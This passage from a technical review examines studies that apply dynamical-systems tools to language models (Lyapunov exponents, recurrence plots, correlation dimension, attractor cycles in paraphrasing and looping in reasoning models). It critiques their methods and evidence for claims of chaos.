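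Some patterns may be unrelated to the task. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) found that trajectories oscillate with a coherence of about −0.4 in every domain and at every model size it tested, and attributed this to the transformer architecture. As with CODI's latent thoughts, unrelated states could produce a similar figure.

### Returning to earlier states

A solution can also revisit states it has already passed through. Pham, Jafari and Salim (2026), in *Is my model “mind blurting”?*, looked for such returns in 3,600 solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to logic puzzles about who lives in which house. They recorded the final-layer state at every token and treated the closest 10% of pairs of states as recurrences. Two measures describe how the recurrences are arranged:

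- Determinism: the share of recurrences in which at least three successive states retrace an earlier stretch in the same order.
- Laminarity: the share in which at least three successive states all stay close to one particular state.

Pham and colleagues interpret high determinism as repetition and high laminarity as stalling. They calculated both in windows of 150 tokens, along with the variety of the retraced stretches, and used the way these measures changed over a solution to predict the size of the puzzle and whether the answer was right:

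| Information used | Puzzle size, nine options (%) | Right or wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 29.0 | 85.6 |
| Recurrence measures averaged over the solution | 16.8 | 55.0 |
| Recurrence measures over time | 36.9 | 85.0 |

Recurrence over time predicts puzzle size better than length does. But the comparison uses a dozen features for recurrence and only one for length, and you can usually tell from the text how many houses a puzzle has. A classifier that used the words, or counted repeated phrases, would be a stronger baseline.

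The recurrence measures predicted correctness no better than length did. Puzzle size alone is quite a good predictor, because the model solved 94% of the easiest puzzles and 2% of the hardest. Based on the published counts, always guessing the more common outcome for each size would be right 77.8% of the time.

If the 10% threshold applies to each solution separately, some pairs will count as recurrences even in a trajectory that never returns to an earlier state.

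### Position and wording

The most thorough controls for position and wording come from Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*. They divided written reasoning into passages and had GPT-5 label each with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, deducing a conclusion or doing arithmetic. In a sample with human labels, GPT-5 agreed with the majority 76% of the time. They then tried to identify the operation from three kinds of information, with these average AUCs:

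| Information used | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the solution | 0.718 | 0.751 |
| Words in the passage | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| Hidden states | 0.937 | 0.899 |

In Qwen3-8B, using position alone gives half the improvement over chance that the hidden states give, and using words alone gives four fifths. Reporting only the hidden states' score of 0.937 would therefore make them seem much more informative than they are.

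Some of the signal remains after these controls. The hidden-state probe still had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.97 among passages from similar positions and, in Qwen3-8B, an AUC of 0.92 among passages that contained vocabulary typical of a different operation. Blocking attention to earlier reasoning also changed the states at the start of a passage, so those states depend on the earlier reasoning as well as the passage's own words.

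The word-based classifiers counted words but ignored their order, so a better text classifier might narrow the gap. Jeong and colleagues test whether a state reveals the current operation, not whether it determines the next state. Carson and Reisizadeh report no comparable controls for their regimes, so those regimes might separate long sentences from short ones, or opening sentences from conclusions.

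## Small perturbations, repetition and chaos in token-by-token generation

A language model chooses dozens of tokens per sentence, and one different choice can change everything it writes afterwards. Jaca and colleagues made tiny changes to prompts and found that the original and new outputs usually stayed identical for a while, then diverged quickly. They describe this as a signature of chaos. The sensitivity is real, but the outputs diverge suddenly because the model chooses a different token, and the measurements don't establish chaos in the mathematical sense. In contrast, small reasoning models often repeat themselves when there is little randomness in the choice of tokens.

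### Measuring how fast two runs separate

For a map of one variable, the Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of the slope along a trajectory:

λ = (1/n) Σ ln |f′(xᵢ)|, as the number of steps n grows without limit

The map that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part takes 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.2. Its slope is 2 everywhere, so λ = ln 2, or about 0.69. Two starting values 0.0001 apart are about 0.4 apart after 12 steps. The gap can't keep doubling after that, because no two states are more than 1 apart. The map is chaotic because its states stay within bounds and any error in the starting value soon ruins a prediction.

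A language model has too many variables for this formula, so researchers estimate λ from pairs of runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt and on a slightly disturbed copy of it.
2. Measure the distance d(t) between the two runs after each token t.
3. Fit a straight line to ln d(t), stopping before the distance levels off. The slope of the line is the estimate of λ.

### A hidden difference, then a different token

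Jaca and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers and hidden states of 1,536 numbers. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Their prompts included a request for a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They disturbed a prompt by adding a random vector of length 0.00035 or 0.0004 to its embedding.

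In about 90% of pairs, both runs generated the same tokens at first, so the difference was visible only in the hidden states. There it could shrink, which gives a negative exponent. Once one run generated a different token, that token became part of the context for every later one, and the distance rose quickly until it levelled off.

An exponential curve fits this pattern badly, as Jaca and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the distance stays at 0.0001 for 200 tokens and then jumps to 0.5. Dividing the logarithm of the total growth by 200 gives an exponent of 0.043 per token. If the jump comes after 100 tokens, the exponent is 0.085. The exponent depends on when the jump happens, even though the distance never grows steadily at that rate. Jaca and colleagues therefore also report how many tokens the runs produce before they first differ.

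A map can be this sensitive without being chaotic. Suppose a state x moves to 0.5x if it is below 0.5 and to 0.5x + 0.5 otherwise. The slope is 0.5 everywhere except at the jump, so λ is about −0.69 for almost every start. But a trajectory from 0.499 converges to 0, and one from 0.501 converges to 1. Nearby states get closer unless the threshold lies between them. Greedy decoding applies a threshold of this kind at every token, so two runs can separate even if the model shrinks small differences everywhere else.

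Jaca and colleagues suggest that the disturbance builds up until it crosses the threshold. It could instead stay small until the model reaches a point where two tokens are almost equally probable. Recording both the size of the disturbance and the gap between the top two tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

The separation looked smoother in sentence embeddings than in hidden states. Each sentence embedding combines many tokens, so even a sudden jump would look smoother.

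### How far attention carries a disturbance

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so a disturbed prompt can influence later tokens only through attention. To test its role, Jaca and colleagues let each token attend only to the most recent w tokens, itself included. With a disturbance of length 0.0001, the result did not change steadily with w:

| Attention window | When the two texts first differed |
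|---|---|
| One token | never |
| Very small | almost immediately |
| Intermediate | never |
| Large | consistently, but later |

With a window of one token, no disturbance can pass from one token to the next. With a very small window, the first generated tokens depend mainly on the last few prompt tokens, which are all disturbed. An intermediate window gives the model more shared context, which weakens the disturbance's effect on the first generated tokens, and the prompt then leaves the window as generation continues.

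The architecture limits that reach. If the window applies in every layer, each layer can carry a disturbance forward by at most w − 1 tokens, so 28 layers can carry it at most 28(w − 1) tokens past the prompt, or 112 tokens for w = 5. If the two runs have produced the same text up to that point, everything that can affect the next token is identical and they will never separate. If the window is large enough to always include the prompt, the runs can still separate at any later token.

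The experiment is good evidence that attention sustains the disturbance, but it doesn't show that the disturbance grows exponentially. Shortening the window also changes what the model writes, so near-ties between candidate tokens may become more or less common.

Jaca and colleagues found that distances between single hidden states were noisy and poorly related to differences in meaning, because the newest hidden state is only part of the system's state. They therefore compared windows of 16 hidden states. Windows of 8 and 32 gave similar results.

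### What stretches a disturbance inside a layer

Jaca and colleagues also used automatic differentiation and power iteration to compute the Jacobian of each part of a layer. In every layer, the feed-forward network can enlarge some disturbances. In all but the first few layers, it enlarges a disturbance in a random direction on average.

Attention can also enlarge disturbances in every layer. A disturbance changes both the vectors that attention averages and the weights of that average. Averaging by itself can't enlarge the disturbance, but the fixed matrices applied to the vectors can. The change in the weights depends on the current text and can enlarge the disturbance further.

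Normalisation has the opposite effect. As in looped models, it removes the part of a small disturbance that points along the state and divides the rest by the state's size, S. Here S is the root mean square of the state's components. For the state (6, 8), S is about 7.1, so a disturbance of (−0.8, 0.6) shrinks to about a seventh of its size, while one of (0.6, 0.8) disappears because it points along the state. If S is below 1, normalisation enlarges the part that remains.

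The residual connection, which adds each block's input to its output, bypasses normalisation and so preserves the part of the disturbance that normalisation removes.

In complete layers, a disturbance grew over the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last ones. Jaca and colleagues found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini-instruct, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. But this growth happens within a single pass through the network, so it doesn't show that differences grow from one token to the next, which is what the Lyapunov exponent is meant to measure.

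### Disturbances close to the rounding error

The model ran in FP16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. Jaca and colleagues found a floor of about that size, below which the difference between hidden states no longer depended on the original disturbance. They write that a disturbance must exceed this floor to be distinguishable from rounding noise, but the sizes they list, 0.00035 and 0.0004, are slightly below it, and the attention-window test used 0.0001.

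The two quantities aren't directly comparable, because the disturbance applies to the prompt's embedding and the floor to activations inside the model. But the stated length, 0.0004, covers the whole disturbance. Even if all of it fell on one token and were spread evenly over that token's 1,536 numbers, each would change by only about 0.00001. Jaca and colleagues point out that the response remained proportional to the disturbance in the range they chose. Rounding could still have affected which runs separated and when. Repeating the experiment in a more precise format would test this.

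Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, examined the effects of rounding at very small scales. Using 32-bit arithmetic, they moved the embeddings of prompts to Llama 3.1 8B in tiny steps. Most steps left the final hidden state exactly the same, but a few made it jump, so the median rate of change was zero and the mean was in the millions.

They also constructed a near-tie between two tokens and shifted the embedding by at most about 0.00000001 in each of two directions. On a grid of such shifts, about 16% of neighbouring points had different winning tokens. So rounding error alone can change a token, without first growing over many steps.

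Averaging can remove much of this effect. In one direction, a single measurement of how much the model stretched a disturbance gave more than 900-fold, but the average of 100 noisy measurements was about 600, close to the 615 expected from the Jacobian. Islam and colleagues call the irregular behaviour chaotic, but they are describing one pass through the network, not a map applied repeatedly.

### Recurrence plots

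A recurrence plot displays recurrences, the close pairs of states that Pham and colleagues counted in solutions to logic puzzles. It has a dot at position (i, j) if

‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ < ε

for a chosen threshold ε. If the states repeat every three steps, state 1 matches states 4, 7 and 10, state 2 matches states 5, 8 and 11, and so on, which produces long diagonal lines. Independent random states give mostly isolated dots. In a chaotic system, the trajectory follows an earlier stretch for a while and then leaves it, so the diagonals are shorter. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026), a textbook, describes their length as proportional to 1/λ.

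Jaca and colleagues compared hidden states by cosine distance and set the threshold so that 3% or 5% of pairs counted as recurrences. When plotted, the recurrences in the first layer were mostly isolated dots, while those in the last layer formed many short diagonals, which they compared with those of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos.

Short diagonals are weak evidence of chaos. In *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis*, Marwan (2010) warns that we can recognise only periodic motion and pure noise from a plot with some certainty. In one of Marwan's examples, each value depends on the previous three plus random noise, and 60% of the recurrences lie on diagonals. In a language model, a repeated phrase could also produce a short diagonal. Jaca and colleagues traced some striped and grid-like patterns to lists and repeated templates in the text.

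### Correlation dimension

The correlation dimension describes how densely a trajectory fills the space around it. The procedure starts with the share C(ε) of pairs of states that lie within a distance ε of each other. For small ε,

C(ε) ∝ εᵈ

where d is the correlation dimension. If the points lie evenly along a line, halving ε halves the number of close pairs, so d = 1. If they fill a flat surface, it leaves a quarter of them, so d = 2. In practice, researchers plot log C against log ε, look for a straight section and measure its slope. Many chaotic attractors have a dimension that isn't a whole number.

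The number of points limits the dimension that this method can detect. N points form about N²/2 pairs. If ε is a fraction ρ of the trajectory's diameter, roughly N²ρᵈ/2 of these pairs are close, and at least one has to be. This gives the Eckmann–Ruelle limit:

d ≤ 2 log N / log(1/ρ)

*Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021) uses ρ = 0.1 as a typical value, which limits the estimated dimension to 6 for 1,000 points and 8 for 10,000. The context window that Jaca and colleagues used holds 3,096 tokens, so the estimate from a single trajectory can be at most about 7. If the true dimension were larger, the estimate would be too low.

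In their experiments, the first layer's states resembled random vectors, while the last layer's looked low-dimensional. The estimated dimension depended on the distance measure, so they treat it as a sign of structure rather than a precise value. A low dimension also doesn't imply chaos. *Detecting Determinism in High Dimensional Chaotic Systems* gives examples of purely random processes with a correlation dimension of about 2.

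Even text that a model reads but doesn't generate has a fairly low dimension. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, had models read articles from a philosophy encyclopedia and recorded the log-probabilities of every possible next token. In well-trained models, the dimension settled at about 6.5. People wrote the articles, so this structure can't come from models processing their own output. Shuffling the words typically raised the dimension above 10, while repetitive text had a low dimension.

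Jaca and colleagues caution that exponents and dimensions need careful interpretation in such large, discrete systems. They recommend treating these measures as comparative and diagnostic tools, not as exact properties of a model. That use is sensible, but it supports a weaker conclusion than that the model is chaotic.

### Chaos without the choice of a token

Chaos is much easier to test for when a model feeds back a continuous vector instead of a chosen token. Jones (2026) did this in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, using released models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. After a fixed prompt, the model receives the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Each new vector replaces the previous one, so the context doesn't grow and the same map applies at every step.

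Jones ran two copies 0.000001 apart, reset them to that distance after every step and averaged the logarithm of the growth to estimate the exponent. Resetting the distance avoids the need to fit a curve to one that soon levels off. Jones varied the temperature, which controls how evenly probability spreads over the tokens, and the strength of a fixed vector added to the hidden states. In one range of settings for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 30% of combinations had a positive exponent and no detected cycle. Of 192 combinations that Jones ran for 100,000 steps, 143 never settled into a cycle. These results are much stronger evidence of chaos than texts that drift apart, but they come from an unusual way of running the model.

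In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, the Jacobian of this loop is

(1/T) Σₚ J

where T is the temperature, J is the Jacobian of the transformer and Σₚ is the covariance of the token embeddings, which measures how widely they spread under the model's probabilities. With only two tokens, Σₚ/T is proportional to p(1 − p)/T, where p is the probability of the leading token. The values depend on how far the leading token is ahead before the model converts its scores into probabilities:

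| Lead in score | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.0005 |
| 0 (a tie) | 0.25 | 2.5 |

As the temperature falls, the loop approaches greedy decoding. Disturbances then almost vanish when one token is much more likely than the others, and grow when two are nearly tied. This fits the pattern in ordinary text, where a difference can leave the output unchanged until two tokens are almost equally likely.

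As in looped models, a small perturbation that grows strongly in one step may not keep growing over many. In Jones's results, the largest factor by which one step could stretch a perturbation was typically well above 1 in both chaotic and periodic loops, so large Jacobian norms inside a layer don't establish chaos.

Rounding can also make the measured exponent positive when the true exponent is negative. If rounding errors have size σ and the two copies start ε apart, the measured exponent can't fall much below ln(√2σ/ε), which is about 2.6 when σ is ten times ε. A true exponent doesn't depend on ε, so changing ε reveals the problem.

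In another test, Jones used 64-bit arithmetic and changed only how the hardware grouped the calculations. The most probable tokens eventually differed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and 7 of 192 periodic ones. In a 16-bit format, nearly all the runs, including the periodic ones, separated within two steps, so disagreement between runs at low precision isn't evidence of chaos.

Jones gave a model with 7 billion parameters 4,000 multiplication problems and let it answer in ordinary text. Accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on prompts whose continuous loop was chaotic, but the gap disappeared after Jones accounted for the difficulty of the problems.

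### Paraphrases that alternate

A model that uses greedy decoding and reads only its last W tokens must eventually repeat itself, because the number of possible windows is finite and each window determines the next. For W = 2 and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, there are about 23 billion windows. For W = 3,096, there are too many for this argument to help predict when repetition will begin.

In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested a window of two tokens from 96 random starts in each of 17 models. In eight of them, a large share of runs ended at a single token that repeated forever. With a window of 16 tokens, no run ended that way in four of the six models tested, so fixed points in very short windows are a poor guide to ordinary text.

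Cycles can also appear when each step produces a whole text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then repeatedly paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The texts tended to alternate between two versions. In one example about the filibuster, "safeguard" and "dominating" became "protection" and "overpowering", then changed back in the next round.

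To measure this, Wang and colleagues computed

τ = 1 − average distance between Tᵢ and Tᵢ₋₂

where Tᵢ is the text after round i and the distance is the share of characters that have to change. The score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A text that never changed would score 1, so τ alone doesn't distinguish a cycle from a fixed point. Comparing every pair of rounds does, and it showed that odd rounds resembled other odd rounds and even rounds resembled other even ones. The cycles are approximate, because a score of 0.81 still leaves a 19% difference between texts two rounds apart.

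The alternation persisted when Wang and colleagues switched at random between four prompts, and when they switched between four models. It also appeared when models repeatedly polished a text or translated it back and forth. Wang and colleagues suggest that cycles arise in tasks that a model can easily reverse, such as paraphrasing, where the original text is often a natural paraphrase of the new version.

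### Reasoning that repeats itself

A model can get stuck repeating the same passage of its written reasoning until it reaches its token limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition. At low temperature, the model that Jaca and colleagues studied looped in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family.

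This suggests another explanation for the low dimension that Jaca and colleagues found in the last layer. Greedy decoding encourages repetition, and repetitive text has a low dimension. When they sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.6 instead, the low-dimensional pattern broke down. They attribute this to randomness suppressing chaos, but a drop in repetition could also explain it. Their example prompts asked for essays instead of solutions to mathematics problems, so the loop rate may not apply to their texts. Measuring repetition in those texts would show whether this explanation is right.

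Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. They distinguish loops of digits from loops of statements. The table shows the percentage of answers with each kind:

| Model | Digit loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1 | 44.9 |
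| QwQ-32B | 24.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 4.4 | 0.3 |

A digit loop isn't always a reasoning error, since some long divisions, such as 1/7, correctly produce repeating digits. Statement loops are clearer failures, and they occurred mostly in reasoning models.

Duan and colleagues compared the hidden states of the same token in successive repetitions of such a loop. The cosine similarity between these states rose to nearly 1, and the distance between them fell towards zero. This is good evidence that the state approaches a cycle, even though the update map isn't exactly the same each time because the context keeps growing.

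Loops may begin before the wording repeats. Duan and colleagues averaged the hidden states of each sentence and grouped these averages into 200 clusters. In their example, the sentences began to cycle through the same clusters while their wording still differed. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) likewise found that states often moved towards a region associated with repetition during the first occurrence of a repeated phrase. Part of this lead is unavoidable, since exact repetition can't be detected until the phrase appears a second time.

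Once a passage has repeated, the model assigns a higher probability to repeating it again. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) gave a model the same sentence about a cemetery over and over, and the probabilities of the sentence's tokens quickly rose and then levelled off. Repetition can therefore reinforce itself even when the model isn't stuck on a problem. Because one token is then far more probable than the others at each step, a small disturbance is unlikely to change which one the model picks.

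Pipis and colleagues trace the start of many loops to errors in learning. Suppose the training text continues with the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If a model can't tell the correct step from nine alternatives, it splits the 70% evenly among the ten, giving each 7%, while the restatement keeps its 30%. Greedy decoding then chooses the restatement every time it reaches the same point. When Pipis and colleagues gave a small model's text from just before a loop to its larger teacher to continue greedily, the teacher didn't loop.

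Higher temperatures removed most of the loops, but the small models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher. Randomness helps a model leave a loop but does not improve its ability to identify the correct next step.
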